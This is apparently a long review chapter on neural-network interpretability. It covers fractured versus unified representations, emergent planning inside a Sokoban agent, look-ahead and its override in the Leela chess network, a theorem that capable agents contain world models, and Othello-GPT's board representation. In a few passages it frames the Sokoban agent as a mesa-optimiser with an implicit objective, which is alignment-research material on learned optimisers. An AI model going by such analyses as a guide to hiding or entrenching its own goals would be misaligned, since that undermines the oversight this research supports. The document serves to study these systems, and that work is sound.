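The neurons differ in the same way. Symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers of the Picbreeder network and persist to the end, so both sides of the face depend largely on the same calculation. The gradient-trained network has learned the two sides separately, which is an example of fracture. Its patterns are mostly asymmetrical for 12 layers and become symmetrical only at the output.

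Images of an apple show entanglement more clearly. In the Picbreeder network that draws the apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side without changing the fruit. In the gradient-trained copy, single weights often change the stem, body and colour together.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the order in which the networks acquired these features. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between iterations 20 and 36, long before they resembled a skull, and later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent trained the other network directly on the finished image, and that network learned the two sides separately. Merging them afterwards would have required many coordinated changes that reduced the loss very little, because the picture was already right. Networks that behave identically can therefore be organised differently inside, depending partly on the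 path that training took.

Having a fixed target may matter more than using gradient descent. In an earlier experiment, Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to try to reproduce particular Picbreeder images without people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. Extra size is only an indirect sign of fracture, but it suggests that an evolutionary algorithm can produce fractured networks too. A suitable architecture is not enough on its own. When Kumar and colleagues kept the skull network's original sparse wiring and trained only its weights, gradient descent failed to reproduce the image in all three attempts.

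### Does the skull say much about large models?

An obvious objection is that these results may not hold at larger scale. The detailed comparisons cover three pictures, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and each network had to learn only one. A single skull provides no evidence that skulls in general are symmetrical, so memorising the two halves separately works well. A network that had to draw a million skulls would gain much more from representing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility but leave the experiment to others. They also suggest that such a network might reorganise late in training, as happens in grokking, when a network suddenly generalises after memorising its examples. But they expect tangles to persist on subjects with little training data, including the frontiers of science.

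They also argue that the order of learning matters. Children learn to count before they learn calculus, while a language model receives text about both from the start. The model may need some arithmetic for calculus problems before its general arithmetic is reliable, and so develop a separate version. This is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with the skull example, and nobody has shown that reordering a large model's training data would fix the problem.

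Human selection is a more serious problem for the comparison. Picbreeder users could only continue a line of images if its descendants looked interesting, and each descendant was a slightly altered copy of its parents. Over many generations this favours networks in which small changes to the weights produce sensible changes to the picture, which is what the one-weight test measures. The Picbreeder networks' success on that test is therefore much less surprising than it first appears. They still prove that well-organised networks for these images exist, but they don't show that a training process without human judgement would find them.

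The gradient-trained skull network might also be orderly in units other than neurons. The researchers checked this by rotating the activations onto the directions in which they varied most, and by changing the weights in random directions. The network still looked disorganised, as did networks with a more standard activation function. These checks make hidden order less likely but don't rule it out, because Saha and colleagues' experiments included tasks that could be separated only by a linear map more general than a rotation.

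For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time instead of 9. A model with one general procedure for adding should reach the same total whatever the objects are, so this suggests fracture. GPT-4 got such sums right, but the researchers point out that it might have acquired either a single procedure or just enough separate ones to cover the common cases. That is a fair reply, but it means that only evidence from inside a model, and never good behaviour, could count against the hypothesis.

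Some of that evidence, however, shows that ordinary training can produce factoring when the data contain independent parts and representing them separately takes far fewer dimensions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers data from several independent processes. A model could represent every combination of their states, or track each process in its own subspace. With five processes of three states each, the combinations span 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, whereas separate tracking needs only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. The paper reports that transformers learn to track the processes separately. The principle is the same as with a penalty on connections, except that here the advantage of separation comes from the structure of the data.

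### What a better representation buys

Two follow-ups from November 2026 test whether the distinction matters in practice. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both follow-ups and on the original skull paper, so neither follow-up is an independent check.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* begins with the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. A network designed by hand can compute |x| and multiply it by one weight, k, so that changing k changes the slope of both arms together. Most networks trained from scratch have no such weight. The experiment trains each network towards a slightly different slope and then back to the original, many times, using only positive values of x. It then measures the error on negative values, which were left out of this training.

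The hand-built networks forgot much less than the trained ones. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage when the researchers retrained them on only part of an image. New networks trained to imitate the well-organised representations also forgot less, so the original architecture is less likely to be the only cause.

The advantage depends on how well the new material fits the old organisation. If the new slope is too different, gradient descent breaks the symmetry even in a hand-built network. The hand-built network also changes its answers for negative x while it learns the new slope for positive x, which is good only because the researchers want the two arms to move together. Someone who wanted to change one arm and keep the other would prefer a network that treated them separately.

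The data also may not settle which regularity is right. Between −1 and 1, a V looks the same as part of a repeating zigzag. A network that represented the zigzag could be just as unified, but a small change to one of its weights might alter the spacing of the zigzag instead of the slope. A network can therefore be called well organised only relative to some range of future changes.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) try to produce regular representations without human selection or hand-building. They train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. They train the main network both to do its task and to produce activations that the autoencoder can reconstruct. Since regular patterns are easier to compress than arbitrary ones, the second objective rewards regularity without specifying which patterns to use. A network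 trained this way to draw the Picbreeder butterfly had internal patterns that followed the butterfly's structure more closely than those of an ordinarily trained network.

They also tested the method on division modulo 97, a form of clock arithmetic on which small transformers often grok. In a typical run with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the transformer fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new problems reliably. A matching run with the autoencoder needed about a twelfth as many steps. When neither version used weight decay, the speed-up was more than 100-fold. These speed-ups are for the fastest variant and count only the transformer's training steps.

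This is the best evidence so far that gradient descent can take a better path without a person choosing it. But compression favours a unified representation more directly than one divided into separate factors. Kumar and colleagues had warned that the most compact description of a skull might leave out separate controls for its jaw and eyes, because they aren't needed to produce a single fixed picture. Similarly, an agent that has pursued one goal throughout training could represent its world very compactly and still have no separate part for the goal.

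## How can an agent come to plan without being given a planner?

An agent can often cross a small grid by reacting to whatever is nearby, but in other tasks it does badly unless it works out the consequences of its moves in advance. One such task is the puzzle game Sokoban, where researchers have traced in unusual detail how a trained network plans ahead.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled floor and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. Most levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight floor.

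### An agent with no planner in its code

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, without a simulator or a planner. An agent earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and a small amount for every step.

The agent's network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory with the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. To update a number, the network combines the values on that square and the squares around it, using a small grid of weights called a kernel, which is the same everywhere on the board. The three layers run three times before every move, and their memory carries over to the next move. If f stands for one run through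 the three layers, s for the memory and i for the encoded picture of the board, then

s_new = f(f(f(s_old, i), i), i).

Repetition lets the network use one routine many times, but nothing in the design specifies what that routine should be.

Guez and colleagues tested for behaviour one would expect from a planner, such as coping with unfamiliar levels, but didn't look inside the network. After a billion steps of training, the DRC agent solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Three agents whose networks imitate the structure of a planning algorithm solved between 56% and 84%. The DRC agent also did nearly as well with seven boxes as with four, although it had never trained on more than four.

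In the most informative test, the agent had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to think. With these steps, the DRC agent solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. An agent with a simpler memory that wasn't laid out like the board showed no such improvement.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a DRC agent often gains extra time to compute by itself. Near the start of a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained new agents that were penalised less for standing still than for walking, and these agents replaced many of their circles with standing still. Most of the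 circling therefore seems to be a way of getting more computation before a push that can't be undone.

These results suggest planning, but they don't prove it. Each kernel reaches only neighbouring squares, so the extra steps might just give information time to travel across the board.

### Reading a plan and changing it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for planning inside the network. It defines an agent as planning if the agent forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

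They guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, and trained probes to read two concepts:

- Agent approach direction: will the agent step onto this square later in the level, and if so, from which direction?
- Box push direction: will the agent push a box off this square later, and if so, in which direction?

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label the squares only after it had finished the level.

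The simplest probe read the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square. With 32 weights for each of five answers, it had 160 parameters, far too few to solve a Sokoban level by itself. Probes that read activations did much better than similar baseline probes trained on the picture of the board, and adding the activations for the surrounding squares hardly improved them. The network therefore stores most of what it represents about a square's future at that square.

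The probes' answers for all the squares usually combine to form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes also change before the agent moves. In one level, the first decoded plan was to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and left the agent unable to get behind the box. Within a few runs through the layers, the plan switched to a longer route that worked. When the agent stood still for five steps, its decoded plans predicted its later actions steadily better. In 2024 experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, a similar probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

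To find out whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. In one set the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of every square on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

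| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way: probe vectors | Random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way: probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one vector to another, so part of the effect in the first two layers may come from simply disturbing the agent. Disturbance can't explain the results for boxes in the third layer. The edits specified only where not to go and how to begin. In the examples shown, the probes then decoded a complete plan for the long route, so the network had filled in the rest.

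In another set of levels, the agent starts near a box that it could immediately push onto a target, but this would block a corridor with another box at the far end. The agent solved none of the 200 levels when it had to move at once, and most of them after some thinking steps. Adding a single direction to the plan, such as one for walking into the corridor, could also make the agent solve these levels without thinking steps. This is probably the best evidence that thinking steps help by improving the plan. If they helped for some unrelated reason, editing the plan shouldn't be able to replace them.

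### How the network builds a route

Bush and colleagues inferred from the way the plans grew that the agent searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the weights that do this. They also inspected the network's 96 channels one by one and found that they could read the plan without probes. For example, one channel is highly active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. They call channels like this path channels and found 59 of them: 20 for the movement of boxes, 10 for the movement of the agent, and 29 that combine several directions.

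A small example shows how the network fills these channels. Suppose part of a level looks like this, with more floor around it for the agent to stand on:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | box | floor | floor |
| Row 2 | floor | wall | floor |
| Row 3 | floor | floor | target |

The box has two shortest routes to the target. It can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. Let R(x, y) be the activation for "push a box right from column x, row y", and D(x, y) the same for pushing it down. Leaving out the other two directions and the gates that control the network's memory, each update of R is roughly

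R(x, y) ← g( e(x, y) + s·R(x, y) + a·[R(x−1, y) + R(x+1, y)] + b·[D(x, y−1) + D(x+1, y)] − c·D(x, y) ),

where g keeps the result within limits, e depends on the picture of the board, and s, a, b and c are positive. D has a matching rule.

The term e starts the routes. It raises both R and D at the box, in column 1, row 1. It also raises R just to the left of the target and D just above it, because a box on either square is one push from the target.

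The a terms extend a route by one square in the direction it is already going. From the box, R spreads right to column 2 and D spreads down to row 2. From the target, the values spread backwards, R to the bottom-left square and D to the top-right one. After this single step, both routes are complete. The b terms let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker than the a terms, so a route normally goes straight until something stops it.

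Walls stop it because e is negative there. If the top-right square is also a wall, R becomes negative on that square, and the a terms carry the negative value back to column 2 and then to the box. The same weights that built the upper route now remove it, leaving the lower route.

If neither route meets an obstacle, the c term determines which one the agent takes. The activations for pushing right (R) and pushing down (D) suppress each other at the box's square. If D is slightly stronger, it weakens R, which then suppresses D less, so D grows stronger still and the agent pushes the box down.

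The researchers tested several of these steps by altering the network. In a level with two equally good routes, they deleted the weights through which two directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. In another level, they replaced the negative values at a wall with positive ones, and the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same replacement stopped the network from pruning a route in 85.1% of tested cases for channels that hold distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold the next ten or so moves. The researchers suggest that negative values in the channels for nearer moves also have other functions, such as suppressing rival directions.

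Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times, which would be a problem for a single map of arrows. The network handles this by keeping the later push in a separate long-term channel, where competition doesn't remove it, and copying it to a short-term channel once the earlier push has happened.

To measure how much the agent depends on the path channels, the researchers erased what those channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. This reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels. The test is less informative about the channels that mark the targets, since the network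 can read the targets from the board again at every step.

In four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, an automatic method found between 28 and 36 channels that predict the movement of boxes or the agent. The kernels that extend routes appeared in all four networks, and the pattern of competition appeared in most of them. The detailed interventions were only on the original network.

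The account of that network is incomplete too. The researchers could not label 21 of its channels and can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. A small, seemingly irrelevant change, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes makes the plan worse.

### Which parts of a planner are present?

Taufeeque and colleagues list four things a textbook search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of which states each action leads to, a rule for what to explore next, and a way to value the resulting plans. The agent has something like each of them.

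The board-shaped channels represent the state. The extension kernels contain part of a model of the game, because they encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right. The negative values at walls encode that the box can't go further. The preference for straight lines is a rule for what to explore. The strength of a route's activations acts as its value, since the network chooses the route with the stronger activations.

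It is less clear that the agent searches, in the sense of comparing several candidate plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that it doesn't, because they couldn't train a probe to find the value of each plan and saw no sign that the network represented alternative plans at the same time. The later paper describes a mechanism in which alternative routes compete, so the earlier conclusion now looks too strong. But the routes compete square by square, and no part of the network is known to compute the value of a whole plan. The agent does search by a loose definition, though in a much more limited way than a chess engine that scores every line it considers.

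Oddly, the path channels also do not represent a route's length as a penalty. Every step reduces the agent's reward, so a well-trained network should value short routes more highly. To test whether it does, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route had two squares missing, the network chose the long one. When the long route had three squares missing and the short one had two, it chose the short one. The agent usually takes the shortest route only because that route is usually complete first.

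Eight channels mainly mark the targets, and some also mark boxes or the agent, so the locations the agent aims for are easy to find. But none of these channels encodes the goal that boxes should end up on targets. That goal is implicit in the kernels that start routes at targets and the signals that stop them there. A developer who wanted the agent to line boxes up against a wall instead would have to change how routes begin and end, not just overwrite one stored goal.

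Taufeeque and colleagues present the agent as the first clear example of a mesa-optimiser that acts in an environment. They have a good case that it decides by forming and selecting plans internally. Their case that it has an explicit objective is weaker, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the system to represent the objective it uses to score its options, and in this agent the same activations serve as both the plan and its value. Like the route planner, the agent has a map and a way of finding routes, but its organisation is more tangled, even though people can now understand much of it.

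### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the two concepts and how many more levels the agent solved with five thinking steps. The two measures rose together, and the agent benefited reliably from extra time only once it represented the concepts well. We would expect this if the plans cause the benefit, but many abilities improve early in training, so the correlation would be weak evidence without the interventions.

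In the 2024 experiments of Taufeeque and colleagues, most of the benefit of thinking steps, or forced pauses, appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit later grew somewhat on hard levels but declined slowly on medium ones. The researchers speculate that the agent had learned when to pace and so needed the forced pauses less.

The competition between directions appeared earlier still. Taufeeque and colleagues measured it in saved copies of their network by comparing two average weights: self, which connects a direction's channels to themselves, and cross, which connects them to the channels of other directions. Their score is

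(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|).

The score rose from −1 to +1 by about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. They describe this as a rapid phase transition, but part of the suddenness comes from the formula, which gives exactly +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, no matter how small they are. The weights were still small at that point and kept growing for the rest of training.

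Hubinger and colleagues warned that part of a search algorithm may be useless by itself, but the mechanism in Sokoban suggests why this didn't prevent a planner from forming. A kernel that extends a route by a single square is already useful when a box is close to a target. Since the network applies the same kernel repeatedly, any improvement to it also improves longer routes. If this is right, training could produce a planner in small steps, each of which earns more reward.

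The network's memory has the same layout as the board, which probably also helped. When Guez and colleagues replaced this memory with an ordinary one, the agent solved 74% of levels instead of 99%. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a ResNet, a standard image network with no memory between moves, and preliminary signs in a DRC agent that plays a version of Pac-Man. But they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

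### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder test, because a player can often choose a good move by recognising familiar patterns. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search, as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removes the search and studies the policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass.

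Unlike the Sokoban agents, this network was trained to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so its examples came from a planner. But it received only the results, and had to learn its own way of predicting them within 15 layers.

The network is a transformer that treats each of the chessboard's 64 squares as a token. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version doesn't, assuming that simple pattern recognition would not be enough for these. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight (the first move), Black's pawn has to take it (the second), and White's rook gives checkmate (the third). If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move while it is still choosing the knight's.

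They tested this with activation patching. They altered each position slightly, in a way that changed Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied activations from Leela's run on the altered position into its run on the original, one square at a time. In the middle layers, the third move's destination square mattered much more than it should if the network considered only the current position. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the right move, log(p/(1−p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced them by only 0.55.

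One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry this information back to where the network uses it. The head often connects the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Setting that connection to zero reduced the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and usually did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A simple probe could also predict the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

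Jenner and colleagues note that they studied difficult puzzles that the network solves, so they can't say how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with other lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied positions in which Leela gives two different first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines by where they lead. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though probes for the seventh were only a little better than the same probes on a random network.

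The mechanism depends heavily on the kind of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and when the line ends in checkmate. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square, no single head matters much. In most of the original puzzles, the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, so the averages probably make the look-ahead seem more uniform than it is. Cruz says the results can't show whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The Sokoban agent is a clearer case because researchers can trace its plans from the weights that build them to the resulting move.

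### When later layers override the look-ahead

A network may work out the right move and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied how Leela's choice of move develops from layer to layer. They used the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and feeds the current activations straight into the part of the network that chooses moves, producing a complete chess player for every layer.

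In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final layer did not. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using almost the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. Nearly half end in checkmate.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles to check whether the intermediate layers had found the right move by luck, without the network computing the winning line. The square of the third move was again unusually important, and the head in layer 12 again carried information from it. Probes could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy. In one forgotten checkmate, the network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%, and deleting the one connection in that head reduced it to 1.0%. So the look-ahead was still raising the probability of the right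 move, but not by enough for the network to choose it.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Measurements of how strongly each layer favours different kinds of move show that the early and middle layers lean towards attack, such as increasing threats against the opponent, while the late layers shift towards safety, such as protecting the network's own king.

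They then steered the network against this shift. They used positions from ordinary games to calculate the direction in activation space that increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way just before the last layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

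This supports the idea that a preference for safe play causes the override, but the 71.7% figure probably overstates how much of the override the preference explains. Any change that makes the network play more boldly helps on puzzles with a surprising sacrifice. With the same steering, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier answer to restore. Sandmann and colleagues also don't know how the network implements the preference.

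The researchers did rule out a mistake in the training objective. Leela's network learns to match how often a search tries each move, so they ran the search on the forgotten puzzles to see what the network would have learned from it. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. More likely, they were too rare to correct a preference that works well in most games.

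That preference also helps make the network strong. In a tournament between players from different layers, the player from the second-to-last layer had a rating of 1,670 and the full network had 2,268, which is a very large difference in chess. Removing the last layer to recover the forgotten puzzles would therefore make the network much weaker overall.

Leela's look-ahead is therefore one of several influences on its moves, and in some positions the others override it. The network's middle layers find some checkmates that it doesn't play, so its moves alone would suggest that it can't find them. Assuming that the look-ahead decides the move would also lead to errors, such as predicting sacrifices that the network never plays.

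Researchers have traced how the Sokoban agent turns its plan into actions. The path channels feed a small set of next-move channels, and editing these next-move channels changed the agent's action in more than 98% of trials. For Leela, nobody has yet worked out in the same detail how the last layer selects between a calculated line and a safer-looking move.

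## Do trained agents hold a world model or a set of local rules?

The Sokoban agent's weights encode what happens when it pushes a box, but that finding comes from analysing one network. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical proof about capable agents in general. It shows that if an agent reliably achieves long enough goals, anyone who can observe its choices can work out approximately how its environment behaves.

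### What an agent's choices reveal

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state is fixed. The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. A world model here is an estimate of P for every combination of state, action and next state.

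A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Suppose the maze agent is on an icy floor, and when it tries to move right from a certain square, it succeeds with probability 0.35. A researcher who doesn't know this number gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

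- Move left now, then try the icy move 20 times and succeed at most k times.
- Move up now, then try the icy move 20 times and succeed more than k times.

There is no time limit, so the opening move doesn't affect the agent's chance of reaching its goal, but it shows which option the agent is pursuing. When k is 6, the chance of more than 6 successes is 58%, so a perfect agent moves up. When k is 7, the chance of at most 7 successes is 60%, so it moves left. From this switch, the researcher can infer that the median number of successes is 7, which gives an estimate of 7/20, or 0.35.

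An imperfect agent makes the switch point less certain. If δ is 0.4, the agent can choose the less likely option only when k is 6 or 7, where the two chances are close. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate between 0.30 and 0.40. The general error bound is looser. Each of the 20 attempts takes two subgoals and the opening move adds one, so n is 41 and the bound is about 0.14. With 100 times as many attempts, the bound falls to about 0.014.

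The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P were 0.001, the same agent's estimate could be wrong by 0.009, nine times the true value. So an agent can be capable without having learned about unlikely transitions.

The theorem doesn't cover agents with only one-step goals, because they only need to know which action is best. If moving right is the most likely way to reach the next square, the agent should move right whether its chance of success is 0.35 or 0.95. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect one-step agent reveal nothing about the size of these probabilities. An agent's choices on longer goals do reveal it, because the agent has to compare the chances of different numbers of successes.

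They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As agents trained on more experience and could handle deeper goals, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the method may be useful in more cases than the proof covers.

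The numbers in the icy-floor example come from *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), which extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see the whole state. For agents that choose at random, the theorem requires δ to be below one half. Otherwise an agent could choose between the two options by tossing a coin and achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.

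The extension to hidden states shows that the goals test whether an agent's opening choice reflects the right probability, without requiring the agent to find its way anywhere. Because there is no time limit, an agent can make the right opening move and then wander at random until it has tried the icy move 20 times. It could therefore be optimal without ever being able to tell where it is. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking longer might make the result false.

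The theorem is about information implied by the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan. A rule follower with enough rules to make all these choices correctly would satisfy the theorem as well as a route planner would. Their conclusion that no general agent can avoid learning a world model is right if "learning a model" means acquiring the information. The theorem doesn't establish whether a network stores that information in a separate part or spreads it across thousands of rules.

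### A board recovered from a list of moves

The most thorough work on that question concerns a network that plays the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns each square.

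Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or any information about which squares are adjacent. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It hadn't just memorised games, since a network trained without the quarter of all possible games that open on C5 had an error rate of only 0.02%.

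Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of about 1.7% on the network's best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The error rate of linear probes was always above 20%, so they concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the problem was the labels. When they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. If m is +1 for a "mine" disc and −1 for a "yours" disc, and t is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, then the disc's colour is the product t·m, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear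 probe can add activations but can't multiply them, so it can read m and still fail to read the colour. It makes sense for the network to use m, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe classified one disc differently. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 if the edits had left them unchanged. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in training. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer.

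These edits are strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses the board, but one-layer versions of the network don't. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) could read the board from one-layer networks with a linear probe, but editing it did not change the predicted moves as expected. Even the smallest of these networks, with a single attention head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A four-layer network with one head per layer did use its board. In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had little effect in the last two layers, although probes were most accurate there.

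The network also finds legal moves in other ways. From about halfway through a game, the right moves often emerge in an earlier layer than a fully correct internal board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, since few squares are still empty. But edits to the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network uses the board alongside any shortcuts.

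### Local rules that build the board

None of this explains how the network works out the state of the board. A person would replay the game, updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

A 2024 analysis of the same network found that it appears to combine many rules about small parts of the board. For example, one neuron in the second layer fires if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is sometimes wrong. If B4 is actually "mine", later layers have to correct the mistake.

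The network chooses legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, such as a row of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the end. For about three-quarters of these patterns, the researchers found an individual neuron in three of the later layers that detects the pattern very accurately. Each of these neurons covers patterns that allow one particular move. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps because moves to corners and edges are rarely legal early on.

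The researchers' best guess was that the network has only a large collection of rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also has a more compact algorithm. A collection of local checks may be a reasonable way to do the job in eight layers. An ordinary program that loops over the board would look much like such a collection if a computer ran all its checks at once. To tell whether the rules amount to one algorithm, researchers would need to know whether a short description could generate them all.

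A trained agent can have both a world model and a set of local rules. Othello-GPT uses local rules to build a representation of the board, which its later layers then use. In Kumar and colleagues' terms, the network looks fractured, because it has separate mechanisms for the same pattern in different places. The Sokoban agent avoids this because its architecture applies the same weights to every square.

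*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the basic experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1% of each model's moves were illegal. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello. When the models produced two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%, although a model that reliably tracks the board should produce the second move about as accurately as the first.

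Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal representations by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The activations matched closely, in some cases even when they fitted the map without paired examples. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. The match does make it less likely that the board representation is peculiar to one network. But models trained on the same games could also share features that aren't the board, such as a record of which squares players have used, so the edits remain the better evidence.

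### Does the model carry over to new tasks?

A network could use the board to predict moves and still fail to use it when learning something else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called the inductive bias probe. The researchers train copies of a network on many small new tasks whose answers depend only on the state, then check whether the copies treat inputs with the same state alike. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read activations.

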